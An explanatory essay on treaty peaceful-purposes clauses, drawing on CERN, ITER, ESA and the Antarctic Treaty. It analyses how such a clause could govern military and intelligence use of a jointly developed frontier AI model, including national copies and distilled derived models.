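# Peaceful-purposes clauses and the military use of a jointly developed AI model

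## What a shared AI model is and why its military use has to be settled

A peaceful-purposes clause is a treaty provision that limits an organisation, its members or its products to peaceful use. European governments wrote one into the 1953 convention that founded the CERN physics laboratory, and later projects in space flight and fusion research have their own versions. Researchers and think tanks have now proposed that several governments jointly fund and develop one advanced AI model, and in December 2026 seven European states took a first step towards a joint laboratory. Governments that build a model this way will have to decide whether any of them may use it for defence or intelligence, which is difficult largely because of what an AI model physically is.

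### Frontier models and their weights

A frontier model is an AI system close to the limit of what anyone can build at the time. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, uses the term for multimodal foundation models (general-purpose systems that handle images or sound as well as text) that are the largest yet by training compute (the number of calculations used in training) and may pose significant risks to national security. By his figures, training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-2. He thought another 10,000-fold increase was possible by 2030, at a cumulative cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, but only if the trend holds. Development costs grow about 3.5-fold a year, according to *Frontier AI initiative*, a paper from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank. This growth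 in costs is the main reason mid-sized states talk about sharing a model.

The definition covers breadth as well as size. Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026), an Italian supercomputing centre's notice of an EU competition to train such a model, defines a frontier model as one "capable of adapting across multiple domains with minimal modification". This breadth matters more than size to someone drafting a rule on military use.

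To train a model, the developer's computers adjust billions of numbers until the model gives good answers. The result is a file containing the final values, called weights. Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, describes them as "just a list of numbers", so keeping them secret is the same task as protecting them from theft. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model and alter it with further training. Guarding the file is hard. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no AI company had yet reached the third of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND, which is roughly the level at which a company could expect to stop criminal gangs or a disloyal employee.

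### Hosted access, national copies and derived models

The laboratory's control over what a member state does with a shared model depends almost entirely on which form of access the members choose.

Under hosted access, the model's weights stay on the laboratory's own computers, and users such as hospitals or ministries send in questions and receive answers. The laboratory can record requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. Governments saw how much power this gives a host in mid-June 2026. According to ABP Live's *Germany, France Join Forces To Build European AI Powerhouse*, the American company Anthropic announced then that, on orders from the US government, it would deny all foreign users access to its top models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A council that could cut off a rule-breaking member would have the same power, so a defence ministry may well hesitate to depend on a model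 hosted this way.

A national copy is a copy of the model's weights that a member runs on its own computers. Defence and intelligence users have a reason to prefer one, since they can enter classified material without showing it to foreign staff. The laboratory cannot read the requests sent to the copy or switch it off remotely, and the member can retrain it to answer questions that the original refused.

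A derived model is made from the shared model, either by training its weights further on new data or by training another model on its outputs. Training on outputs is a form of distillation and does not require the weights, so a member with only hosted access could collect many answers and train a smaller model to imitate the original. Members could therefore get around a clause that covers only "the model" by using a derived one. Distillation is also an ordinary way to spread the benefits of an AI system. The last step of Brundage's plan, for example, is to distribute distilled versions around the world.

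### The laboratory, its council and the proposals

The laboratory, the international organisation that trains and runs the shared model, would answer to its member states. They would fund it, perhaps with private partners, and send representatives to a council that would vote on matters such as the budget, the research programme and the admission of new members. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, the council would presumably also decide who may use the model.

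CFG's *Building CERN for AI* describes one possible design. A board of member representatives would protect the institution's mission. Two independent expert boards would advise it, one on whether the work still fits that mission and the other on scaling and deployment. The member countries would keep ultimate control. The think tank put the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. It favours a Joint Undertaking, a type of body that the EU can set up under its own treaties, so the governing text might be an EU regulation rather than a new treaty.

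The proposals differ widely on who would join. Brundage, an AI policy researcher, wants a "CERN for AI" for civilian rather than military purposes that begins with a small coalition of companies and countries and keeps growing. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, would bring together "AI bridge powers", mid-sized economies that could pool their resources to avoid relying on the United States or China. CFG would start with the states of the EU and the European Economic Area, plus trusted research partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Belfield proposes an American-led public-private partnership between the United States and its allies.

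### How far Europe has got

No laboratory of this kind is operating yet. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission in Paris on 2 December 2026. The founders promise an open, non-profit research lab with more than €1 billion to start it, according to the French presidency's press release, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD and the German firm Schwarz Digits, have committed €800 million over five years. Part of that is computing time and engineering help, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. The states plan to add 100 million hours a year on public GPUs, the chips used to train AI models.

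These are modest resources for frontier work. Supplying a hundred million hours a year takes about 11,400 chips running day and night, whereas each of the "gigafactories" the Commission wants built would use around 100,000, according to RCR Wireless' *Inside InvestAI* (2025). CFG's proposed budget for a full "CERN for AI" is about thirty times larger than EFAI's. The founders also want to work on models of the physical world, new learning methods and simulation, so EFAI may never produce a general-purpose shared model. It could still produce something armies want, such as a model that predicts how a physical scene will change after an action, which is as useful for drones as for factory robots.

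EFAI is planned as two bodies. The states are preparing a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (an EU legal form for joint digital projects) to pool the computing time and hold shares in the laboratory. The laboratory, a non-profit European company, will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them. Neither body existed at the launch, and Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* described both as still in preparation. The organisers expect operations to begin in the second quarter of 2027.

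Libnanews also noticed that the founders had not decided which licences the laboratory will use to publish its results, models and weights. This may be the most important decision for military use. If the laboratory lets anyone download its weights, every army can have the equivalent of a national copy, and a promise among seven governments would restrain only those governments.

EFAI appears to have grown out of an earlier plan, the European Frontier AI Initiative, since the two share leading sponsors and research themes. That plan dates from October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*, and was launched at a Berlin summit the following month. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*, reported that the lab was due to start in late March. A few weeks later, its funding, location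 and leadership were still undecided (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*). If the two are the same project, the December launch came about eight months late. CFG had expected the initiative to take on dual-use research, which serves both civilian and military ends, and listed defence systems among the uses that need reliable AI, so at least some of the initiative's supporters had military as well as civilian users in mind.

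Several other European projects are easy to confuse with a joint laboratory. The Commission itself has called the gigafactories, which are computing sites, a "CERN for AI". They are also some way off, since the EU opened its call for seven of them only at the end of July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). The competition that Cineca announced will fund a single project to train a frontier model, according to EuroHPC JU (2026), the EU's supercomputing body. The Franco-German AI centre that the German broadcaster DW described in June 2026 is an agreement between two research institutes.

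### Why a model is harder to keep civilian than an accelerator or a reactor

Three organisations offer the closest comparisons. CERN, near Geneva, runs particle accelerators for physicists from its member states and beyond. The European Space Agency (ESA) develops rockets, satellites and scientific missions that its members fund together. ITER is a fusion reactor that the EU, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building in southern France. The founding texts of all three deal with military use, but their wording differs.

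An accelerator is fairly easy to keep civilian. CERN's largest one fills a tunnel 27 kilometres long, and no member can remove it. Nuclear fission reactors are harder to keep civilian because their fuel and by-products can go into bombs, but inspectors can weigh and count the material. Belfield thinks frontier AI shares some of this advantage. Training needs huge, visible sites and chips from a handful of suppliers, a supply chain he finds more concentrated than the one for nuclear material. This is a good argument for training, but it helps much less afterwards, because the weights fit on ordinary storage drives and can be copied without removing the original, so an inspector would find nothing missing.

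The model's breadth causes a separate problem, because the same skills can serve civilian and military work. A hospital might use the model to read scans, pull together a patient's records and rank cases by urgency. A targeting cell, the group in a military headquarters that selects and checks targets, could try the same model, unmodified, on aerial photographs and intelligence reports, since both jobs involve reading images, combining documents and ranking. Software security is a less hypothetical case. ABP Live noted that the two Anthropic models that foreign users were to lose in June 2026 had a reputation for finding weaknesses in software. Once a weakness is known, a hospital's technicians can repair it, but a military cyber unit can also exploit it. Inspecting the model's weights will not show which will happen, so the rule has to address what people do with the model.

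The members also have to settle military use early. Brundage wants security so tight that weights could leave only through "a highly visible series of decisions with many people involved", and those people need to know what they may approve. If the treaty left military use out, each member would be free to use whatever access it had for military purposes, because a state may generally do what it has not agreed to refrain from. The members may also want different things. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the US has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%, and warn that states which hold back from frontier AI could fall behind in military operations as well as in science and productivity. A government that joins because of that warning will see a civilian-only rule differently from one interested mainly in hospitals.

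### Three possible rules

The basic choice is between a ban, unanimous approval and national discretion.

- Under a ban, no member may put the shared model to military use or intelligence use, the latter meaning use by or for agencies that collect or analyse information secretly for the state. The council may still have to judge whether a particular use falls within the ban, but it has no power to permit one that does.
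- Under unanimous approval, a member that wants to use the model for defence or intelligence submits the proposed use to the council. It may go ahead only if every other member agrees or at least does not object, so any one government can block it.
- Under national discretion, each member decides for itself, under its own law, whether its armed forces and agencies may use the model. The council has no vote on the matter, although the treaty can still oblige members to report such use or to respect certain limits.

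## Whose conduct the clause binds in the CERN and ITER texts

A drafter has to decide whose conduct the peaceful-purposes clause will govern before choosing between a ban, unanimous approval and national discretion. The clause can bind the laboratory, so that its staff do no military work. It can bind the member governments in how they use the shared model. Or it can attach to the model itself, so that anyone who receives the weights also takes on the duty. The CERN Convention binds only the laboratory. The ITER Agreement binds the organisation and its members, and adds a rule on passing technology to outsiders. Under CERN's wording, a member's army could run its own copy of a shared model without breaching the clause.

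### What CERN's Article II requires

Under Article II(1) of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research*, the organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". The same sentence requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The wording matches the original text printed in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (1953).

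The peaceful-purposes clause in CERN's convention binds "the Organization", which means CERN itself. Where the convention binds the governments, it calls them "Member States". *Zakon o ratifikaciji Konvencije o ustanovitvi Evropske organizacije za jedrske raziskave* (Uradni list RS, 2025), Slovenia's ratification law, includes the full text. Member states must pay their contributions, make it easier to exchange people and scientific information, and leave the staff free from political influence. No article requires them to keep CERN's results from their armed forces.

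Article III(6) of the CERN Convention supports the same reading. It lets a member withhold any information if it considers that sharing it would harm its security, and the member is the only judge of that. The founders evidently expected some governments to have military secrets and to join anyway.

Whether something is "work for military requirements" seems to depend on whom the work is for. A detector built to a defence ministry's specification would be military work, but the same detector designed for a physics experiment does not become military work if an army later finds a use for it. "No concern with" is wider than a ban on doing such work, and probably covers advising on it or sponsoring it. Because the sentence uses the word "military" and not "peaceful", it covers purely defensive military requirements too, and CERN avoids the argument over whether national defence is a peaceful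 purpose.

Article II(2) adds a second limit by restricting CERN to building and running accelerators, studying cosmic rays, and organising cooperation in nuclear research. The council can add a programme by a two-thirds majority of all the members, but only if the programme fits this list, so it cannot vote to add military research. An AI laboratory would find this hard to copy because its members want a general-purpose model, and a list of permitted subjects for such a model would be either very long or very vague.

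CERN's duty to publish has some of the same effect as a military ban. A secret weapons project is difficult to run in a laboratory that has to release its results, and no member gets a private military advantage from results that everyone receives. However, any army can read what CERN publishes, including the armies of countries that have never paid for it. In a CERN statement on the laboratory's 60 years, Rolf Heuer said that the commitments to fundamental research and open results had "ensured peaceful collaboration between scientists from all countries", although as director-general he had an obvious interest in saying so. The rule has also had few hard tests, because high-energy physics has offered armies little that they could use quickly.

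### Why the founders left the members free

The convention took four years to prepare. Kowarski reprints the main documents in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*: a message from the physicist Louis de Broglie to a 1949 conference in Lausanne, a 1950 UNESCO resolution, a 1952 agreement that set up a provisional council, and the convention. The drafting committee finished its work in Paris in the last week of June 1953. Nine countries signed on 1 July, according to CERN, and three more said they would follow shortly.

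The founders' differing positions probably best explain why the clause took this form. Britain had tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952 and was not going to promise to keep nuclear physics out of its weapons. Sweden and Switzerland were neutral, and Yugoslavia was a communist state outside the Soviet bloc, so none of them could comfortably join a laboratory with ties to NATO's armies. The Allied occupation authorities still restricted nuclear research in West Germany. All of these countries could accept a rule that kept the laboratory civilian but did not bind their governments. The rule presumably helped in Geneva too, where the local communist party forced a referendum against the laboratory in 1953 and lost.

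A stricter rule would also have been fairly pointless because CERN publishes its results. A ban on military use by its members would have put them at a disadvantage to non-member countries, whose scientists can read the same papers.

### How CERN has applied the rule

CERN's rule does not cover what its researchers do elsewhere. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann advised on bombing strategies in Vietnam while doing research at CERN. His advisory work had nothing to do with the laboratory, but it caused anger across Western Europe. Article II gave the protesters little basis for a complaint, since CERN itself had done nothing military. The council had another option under Article VI, which lets it approve general conditions for visiting researchers.

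CERN has gone beyond the words of the convention in its technology transfer. In 2010 it adopted an intellectual property policy, partly because its member states had asked for one. Under that policy, CERN passes on technology for commercial use or other fields of research through a formal written agreement. CERN's *ARIES AMICI workshop presentation* lists a ban on transfer for military applications among the founding principles of this work. CERN's *Technology Scouting and Promotion to Contract* explains that CERN insists on a contract because a contract can stop others from putting the technology to military use, which publication cannot do. A company that licenses a CERN detector therefore accepts a military ban that no member government has accepted.

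This binds the product only while CERN owns something that others need permission to use. Under the usual definition of open source, a licence may not exclude any field of use, so CERN cannot release a program as open source and also forbid armies to run it. When CERN put the World Wide Web's software into the public domain in 1993, it gave up any control over military use of it.

CERN also applies the principle to its donors. Its *Fundraising Ethical Policy* prohibits raising money from supporters whose main business is weapons or other military industry, or who earn significant income from it. An AI laboratory would struggle to follow the same rule because its likely partners are chipmakers and cloud companies, many of which sell to defence ministries.

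Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 raised the question of whether a civilian laboratory should work with institutes in a country at war, which Article II does not settle. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) describes how cooperation with Russian and Belarusian institutions stopped and how international civilian projects excluded their scientists. CERN's council let its agreements with the two countries run out in 2024 but kept a separate one with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an intergovernmental institute at Dubna, near Moscow. Either decision was compatible with Article II, which governs CERN's own work and covers a partner's work for its own army only if CERN contributes to it. Members of an AI laboratory who want to be able to exclude a partner for its conduct in a war will need a separate rule on who may take part.

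The same paper discusses Germany's "civil clauses", voluntary commitments by universities and research institutes to work only for civilian and peaceful goals. Like CERN's Article II, they bind the institution but not the government. The European Commission and some national governments have recently begun to question whether these clauses are still useful, and the paper objects to attempts to open research institutions to military purposes. An AI laboratory founded now should expect the same pressure. A later council could drop a civilian rule that was only laboratory policy, but removing one from the treaty would require an amendment.

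### ITER's Article 20, paragraph by paragraph

Seven parties signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) in Paris in November 2006. The EU takes part through Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. Article 20 covers peaceful uses and non-proliferation (efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons). The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006) sets out the article in six numbered paragraphs.

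Paragraph 1 requires both the organisation and its members to use material, equipment or technology "generated or received pursuant to this Agreement" solely for peaceful purposes. "Generated" covers what the project creates, such as a new way of controlling hot plasma. "Received" covers what someone hands over because of the project, such as the design of a magnet that Japan supplies and European engineers install. A member that found a military use for either could not pursue it, at least if that use was not peaceful.

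The second sentence of paragraph 1 limits the duty. Members keep their rights over anything they "acquired or developed" independently of the agreement, and may use it for their own purposes. Some such exemption was probably unavoidable. China, India, Russia and the United States have nuclear weapons, as does France, which takes part through Euratom. Several of these countries study fusion in their weapons programmes. Without the exemption, a government might have feared that joining ITER would put its existing military research under the clause.

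Euratom is the party to the ITER agreement, but the armed forces belong to its member states. The Commission addressed this in its decision by recalling that such agreements bind the member states as well as the Community's institutions. The same problem could arise if the EU itself joins an AI laboratory, so the drafter should state explicitly that the clause also covers the armed forces and agencies of the EU's member states.

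Paragraph 2 bars the organisation and the members from transferring the technology to any third party for use in making nuclear weapons, or for "any non-peaceful purposes". Whether a transfer is lawful therefore depends on what the recipient intends to do with the technology. If a member sells a component in good faith and the buyer later resells it to a missile factory, it is unclear whether the member has broken the rule. Paragraph 2 does not bind the buyer directly, because the buyer is not a party to the agreement. To bind the buyer, the member would have to put the same limit into their contract, as CERN does.

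An annex on intellectual property adds two safeguards. The council must agree unanimously on the rules for licensing ITER's technology to third parties from non-member countries, and members must keep records of the licences they grant and make them available to one another. The annex also encourages members to find uses for the technology outside fusion, so the parties did not want the peaceful-purposes clause to hold back ordinary commerce. Outside interest is growing. Becoulet reports in a presentation on the project that a workshop with the private fusion industry in May 2024 drew 350 participants, and that ITER is preparing a systematic way for companies to get access to its documents, within legal limits. Each document released this way could raise the question of whether paragraph 2 is being followed.

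Under paragraph 3 the organisation and the members must take "appropriate measures" to carry out the article, and the council must adopt a policy on peaceful uses and non-proliferation. Article 6 requires unanimity for that policy, so any one of the seven members can stop the council from spelling out what the clause means. In paragraph 4 the parties agree to consult on any issue the article raises. The article does not provide for inspections or penalties. The later section on the response to a breach covers the agreement's rules on disputes and withdrawal.

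Under paragraph 5, nothing in the agreement requires a member to transfer anything in breach of its national export controls, the laws under which a government decides which sensitive goods and technical data may leave the country. Companies must follow these laws too. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ITER Export Control Awareness Information* (2012) warns American suppliers that they are responsible for their own compliance, even when the customer is an international project to which the United States belongs. Paragraph 6 does not affect the parties' other non-proliferation treaties.

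The parties did not define "peaceful", and their only concrete example of a non-peaceful purpose is making or acquiring nuclear explosives. It is unclear whether a member's navy could use an ITER magnet in a ship's engine. The next section discusses the meaning of "peaceful".

Under Article 16, on dismantling the reactor, France will take over the buildings and machines when ITER closes, and it must accept that Article 20 continues to bind it. The members of an AI laboratory need an equivalent provision. If the laboratory shuts down or a company buys it, the duty should pass to whoever ends up with the weights.

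### How ITER has carried out the article

ITER's council set up a working group on export control in June 2008 because it had to control how information from the members spread, according to *Roberts to Head ITER Export Control Group* (2009). By April 2009 the group was going through drafts of two council policies, one on export control and the other on peaceful uses and non-proliferation (ITER, *Export Control Group meets in Washington*, 2009). In October 2010 the group had nearly finished its lists of goods that might need export licences, but it was still only proposing a process for putting the peaceful-uses policy into practice (ITER, *Export Control Working Group meets in Tokyo*, 2010).

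Day to day, the group worked mostly to avoid delays. It brought together about twenty people from governments, export control authorities and the domestic agencies through which each member supplies its share of the reactor. Akko Maas, the ITER official who handled the subject, spent months comparing the members' lists of controlled goods with the parts of the reactor, as ITER's *Anything to declare?* recounts. He worried that customs officers would hold up a component on its way to the site. The group also had to discuss what to do if ITER itself developed technology that needed controls.

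Maas reports in *Export Control* (2013) that by December 2013 ITER had issued 20 end-user certificates, documents in which the recipient of sensitive goods states what it will use them for. ITER had also received about 6,000 documents in more than 100 submissions. Maas stressed that national laws came first and that the working group would not interfere with a member's own procedures.

These numbers are evidence that ITER built a working system for sensitive goods and documents coming into the project. They are much weaker evidence about the promise in paragraph 1, because an end-user certificate from ITER commits only ITER. It gives the other members no information about whether, say, an American or Chinese weapons laboratory has used something it learned from the project, so the parties mostly rely on one another's word for that.

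Article 20 has not stopped governments on bad terms from working together. Russia had 68 people on ITER's staff at the end of 2021, two months before it invaded Ukraine, and 93 at the end of 2024, according to ITER's *Staffing and Financial Data* (2025). It paid almost €25 million in cash during 2024 and sent 13 truckloads of electrical switching equipment. Article 20 covers only what a member does with ITER's technology, not its other military conduct, so the war did not put Russia in breach of it. Some governments will see that as a strength because the project survived, but others would not want to share a frontier model with a country in Russia's position, even if it carefully obeyed the clause.

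### Applying the two texts to a shared model

If the members of an AI laboratory copied CERN's sentence word for word, the staff could not train a version of the model to an air force's specification or take a defence ministry's money to improve its reading of radar images. They probably could not give armed forces hosted access either, because the laboratory's own computers would process each request. But once the laboratory had delivered the weights to a member's science ministry, that ministry could pass them to the army, because the laboratory itself would have had no concern with anything military. Armies prefer having their own copy to hosted access.

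CERN's clause binds the organization but not its member states. This is workable because CERN publishes its results, so its members' armies get nothing that other armies lack. If an AI laboratory adopted the same clause but kept its model weights secret, its members' armies would have an advantage. Publishing the weights would remove that advantage but would also let criminal groups run the model, so it is a far more serious step than publishing a particle measurement. A CERN-style clause is about as much as the laboratory's founders can enforce if they publish the weights, but if they keep the weights closed, they will need to bind the members as well.

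ITER's wording would do that, and it suits a closed model better. The table compares how the two texts would apply to some likely cases. The right-hand column assumes that the members have agreed to count military use as non-peaceful, an agreement ITER's parties never made.

| What happens | Does CERN's wording forbid it? | Does ITER's wording forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory trains a version for an air force | Yes | Yes |
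| A member's army sends requests to the hosted model | Probably, since the laboratory runs it | Yes |
| A member's army runs a national copy | No | Yes |
| A member gives the weights to an arms manufacturer | No, unless the laboratory's licence does | Yes |
| A non-member's army downloads published weights | No | No, since it is not a party |
| A member trains its own defence model partly on the shared model's outputs | No | Open to dispute |

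A clause for an AI model needs to replace ITER's phrase "material, equipment or technology", which suits magnets and blueprints. Weights are presumably technology, but the model's answers may not be. Oak Ridge's notice treats "technology" as technical data, which would cover an answer explaining how to stabilise a drone in high wind. The word is hard to apply to an answer that sorts 300 photographs by whether they show a tank. A drafter should instead name the weights, outputs, code, training data and any unpublished methods.

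Methods may be the hardest item on that list to control. A researcher who spends three years at the laboratory and then joins a defence ministry will remember which training techniques worked, and in a fast-moving field that knowledge can be as valuable as the file. ITER's annex can treat know-how as intellectual property only if someone has documented it, and the rest leaves with the researchers. Staff contracts can help a little by setting conditions such as a waiting period before military work, but a member that sends its best engineers to the laboratory will want them back.

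The sixth paragraph of Article 20 would do little harm in an AI treaty, but the fifth deserves caution. In ITER it stops the project from overriding national law. In an AI treaty it could let one government withhold the chips, code or data it had promised, and might let the host country stop the laboratory from sending weights to another member. Few governments will think this far-fetched after the American order of June 2026 that cut foreign users off from Anthropic's best models. The members could keep the fifth paragraph but narrow it by requiring each government to declare in advance which of its export laws apply to the project.

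### When a derived model counts as independent

ITER's exemption for independent technology works fairly well for hardware, because records show who made a magnet and who received it. The exemption is much less clear for models, because one model can be trained on another's outputs without access to its weights.

Suppose a defence ministry used its own computers and archive to train a model to read aerial photographs before its country joined the laboratory. After the country joins, the ministry's researchers send 500,000 public photographs to the hosted shared model and ask it to describe every vehicle and building. They combine the answers with 4.5 million descriptions by the ministry's own analysts and train their model further on the whole set, so one example in ten comes from the shared model. The ministry gives the improved model, which contains none of the shared model's weights, to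 a targeting cell.

The ministry can reasonably argue that this model is independent. It designed the model, paid for the computing, wrote nine-tenths of the new examples and did all the training at home. ITER's annex gives this argument some support, because it classes intellectual property as "background" if a member developed it before the agreement or outside its scope, and as "generated" if it arose in carrying out the agreement. A ministry building its own targeting software is hardly carrying out the laboratory's programme. The ministry could also argue that a description of a parked lorry is not "technology".

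The other members would rely on the word "received" in Article 20, which limits what a member may do with what it receives. The ministry received half a million answers because its country belonged to the laboratory. Training a targeting model on those answers uses them for a purpose assumed here not to be peaceful. On this reading, the breach happens when the ministry starts the training run, so nobody has to decide what the finished model is. The exemption still protects the ministry's original model, which it may keep using as before.

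I̶f the clause names outputs, the other members have the better argument.

 

Without that word in the text, the ministry could win on the meaning of "technology" alone. Even then, the members would have to decide what happens to the improved model, because nobody can remove the answers from its weights afterwards. The practical remedy is to go back to a copy saved before the model was trained on the answers and retrain it without them. A clause could require members to keep such a copy.

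The case is simpler if the ministry starts from a national copy and trains the shared weights further on its own photographs. The result is an altered version of something the ministry received, and calling it independent would make the clause meaningless. ITER's annex calls such versions "improvements", a term that includes derivative works. Article 20 does not use the term, but an AI treaty should use it in its peaceful-purposes clause.

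At the other extreme, a ministry might train on text from the public internet, some of which other people wrote with the shared model's help. The ministry cannot practically find and remove every such page. If any trace of the shared model brought a new model under the clause, the clause would cover almost every model that a member trained later, and governments with defence programmes would refuse to sign.

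The members therefore need to choose a dividing line. A numerical threshold, such as 1% of the training examples, is easy to state but also easy to get around, because a few thousand well-chosen answers can teach a model more than a million poor ones. It would be fairer to test how much the shared model contributed. The ministry would train a second model without the shared model's answers and compare the two. If the first recognised 90% of the vehicles in a set of test photographs and the second recognised 82%, the shared model clearly made a difference. But the ministry would have to pay for the training twice and show outsiders how good its targeting software is.

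A test of knowledge looks more workable. It asks whether the member deliberately used the shared model's weights or outputs to train a model for a purpose that the treaty forbids. A clause on these lines might read:

> A member shall not knowingly use the weights or outputs of the shared model, directly or through another model, to train a model for a use that this treaty forbids. A member remains free to use any model that it developed without knowingly using those weights or outputs.

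"Through another model" is meant to stop a civilian ministry from collecting the shared model's answers, training a harmless-looking model on them and letting the army use that one to train its own. "Knowingly" protects a ministry that unwittingly picked up some of those answers from the internet. It also makes a breach harder to prove, since the evidence of what a ministry knew is in its own files. ITER's rule on licence records suggests a partial solution, in which each member could keep a register of the models it has trained on the shared model's weights or outputs, record the purpose of each, and open the register to the other members.

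## What "peaceful" means and who decides, as ESA and Inmarsat show

ITER's parties never defined "peaceful", and neither did the governments that founded ESA or Inmarsat, an organisation that ran communications satellites for ships. International lawyers read the word in two ways. The non-military reading excludes all military activity, including national defence. The non-aggressive reading excludes only the unlawful threat or use of force, so armed forces may do anything that serves defence. Governments have used the word even more loosely, as India did when it called its 1974 nuclear test a peaceful explosion. A drafter who writes "peaceful purposes" into an AI treaty without defining it leaves later officials to choose the reading. ESA's officials went from avoiding defence work to running a programme with a defence mandate without any change to Article II of its convention.

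### The argument over spy satellites

The two readings date from a dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union, and each government's reading followed fairly closely from what it wanted to do in orbit. American satellites began photographing Soviet territory in 1960. The Soviet government argued that only non-military uses of space were peaceful, and in 1962 it proposed a ban on gathering intelligence by satellite. The American government replied that "peaceful" meant "non-aggressive" and that its satellites were therefore lawful. The Soviet government dropped its objection in 1963, by which time it was flying spy satellites too.

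The two countries then helped to negotiate the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. *The Concept of "Peaceful Purposes"/"Peaceful Uses"* (Gantt, 2003) prints the treaty's Article IV in full. The article's first paragraph forbids states to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit or station them elsewhere in space, and does not use the word "peaceful". The second paragraph covers only the Moon and other celestial bodies, which states may use "exclusively for peaceful purposes". It forbids military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres there, but allows military personnel to take part in scientific research.

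Gantt, a Washington lawyer, sets out the American case. Article III of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to follow international law in space, including the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence in Article 51. Gantt argues that a state cannot defend itself without preparing to, so the right covers standing forces and defensive equipment, in space as on the ground. He adds that the first paragraph of Article IV keeps only weapons of mass destruction out of orbit, which leaves reconnaissance satellites and even defensive lasers lawful.

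The point about orbit shows only that Article IV does not reserve orbit for peaceful purposes, not what the phrase means in a treaty that does apply it. ESA's convention applies it to everything the agency does, so only the argument from self-defence is relevant to ESA.

The case for the non-military reading rests on the Moon paragraph, which bans a military base on the Moon even if the base is purely defensive. The permission for military personnel also supports this reading, because soldiers would hardly need permission to do research if "peaceful" already allowed defence work. Supporters of the non-aggressive reading can reply that the list of banned activities would be unnecessary if "peaceful" already excluded everything military. Each reading therefore makes some of the text redundant, and the wording alone does not settle the dispute.

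For an AI treaty, the more important objection to reading "peaceful" as "non-aggressive" is probably that a clause excluding only aggression would add very little to the governments' existing obligations to one another. The UN Charter already forbids its members from committing aggression, whatever tools they use.

### How the Antarctic Treaty avoids the argument

Twelve governments, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, had found better wording eight years earlier. Article I of the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 reserves the continent for peaceful purposes only and prohibits "any measures of a military nature". It lists bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests only as examples, so the ban also covers military measures it doesn't name. The next paragraph allows military personnel and equipment for scientific research or any other peaceful purpose. An air force crew can therefore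 fly fuel to a research station but cannot use the flight to practise for war.

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty reused much of this text but left out the general phrase and kept only the list. If a country sent soldiers to the Moon to watch a rival's spacecraft, it could argue that the treaty permits this because watching is not on the list. In Antarctica, it would have to explain why watching a rival for military reasons was not a military measure.

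The Antarctic Treaty's limits also depend on what people are doing, regardless of whether they are soldiers. An AI treaty written the same way could forbid military use and still let an army doctor use the shared model to study malaria.

Governments presumably accepted such strict wording because they had few military plans for Antarctica. Members of an AI laboratory would give up much more, since their armies could use the model as soon as it was ready. The Antarctic Treaty is therefore a good source of wording, but weak evidence that governments would agree to the same terms for a frontier model.

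### ESA's move into defence

Under Article II of ESA's 1975 convention, the agency's purpose is to promote European cooperation in space "for exclusively peaceful purposes", a phrase that also appears in the preamble. Klimburg-Witjes of the University of Vienna calls the meaning of "peaceful" "ill-defined".

For its first decades ESA mostly kept away from defence. The EU Institute for Security Studies' *Space and security policy in Europe*, a 2003 paper, attributes this to the clause, which had traditionally hindered the agency from taking on openly security-related work. Even so, Ariane rockets, which ESA had developed, launched the Helios-1 military satellites and several other military payloads, and ESA's technical centre in the Netherlands hosted tests of Helios-1. In 1993 an ESA committee recommended keeping an open mind about helping the Western European Union, a defence organisation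 of the time, to set up satellite surveillance.

Pressure grew once the EU began to build a common defence policy. ESA asked three outside advisers, including former Swedish prime minister Carl Bildt, to consider its future in light of the EU's plans. In late 2000 they reported that the defence policy would be incomplete without a clear space component, according to the Transnational Institute, a research group that opposed the change. By 2003 ESA had formally re-examined the legal meaning of its convention. According to the EU Institute for Security Studies, the agency concluded that the text did not restrict its capacity to run programmes for defence and security, or for the public bodies responsible for them. It also introduced security clearances.

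Two joint projects with the EU made the question practical. Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, was to include an encrypted signal for government users, about half of whom were expected to be military, according to a European Commission survey. GMES, the Earth observation programme now called Copernicus, began with disasters and the environment, but in a 2003 White Paper the EU already planned to rely on it for a large part of Europe's security and defence observation needs. In January 2007 an ESA official told visitors from NATO's staff college that the agency assumed GMES would deliver products to military and paramilitary users. The Transnational Institute cites another presentation from the same visit as its evidence that ESA now took "peaceful" to mean "non-aggressive".

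The hardware had changed much less than the vocabulary. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, judged in its 2006 yearbook that the shift was "more psychological than substantive", because satellites take so long to plan and build. But the new vocabulary did make the shift easier. FlightGlobal, reporting on an earlier EU policy paper, noted that supporters of space projects with military applications increasingly justified them as "security-related". An AI treaty that bans "military" use but does not address "security" would invite the same relabelling.

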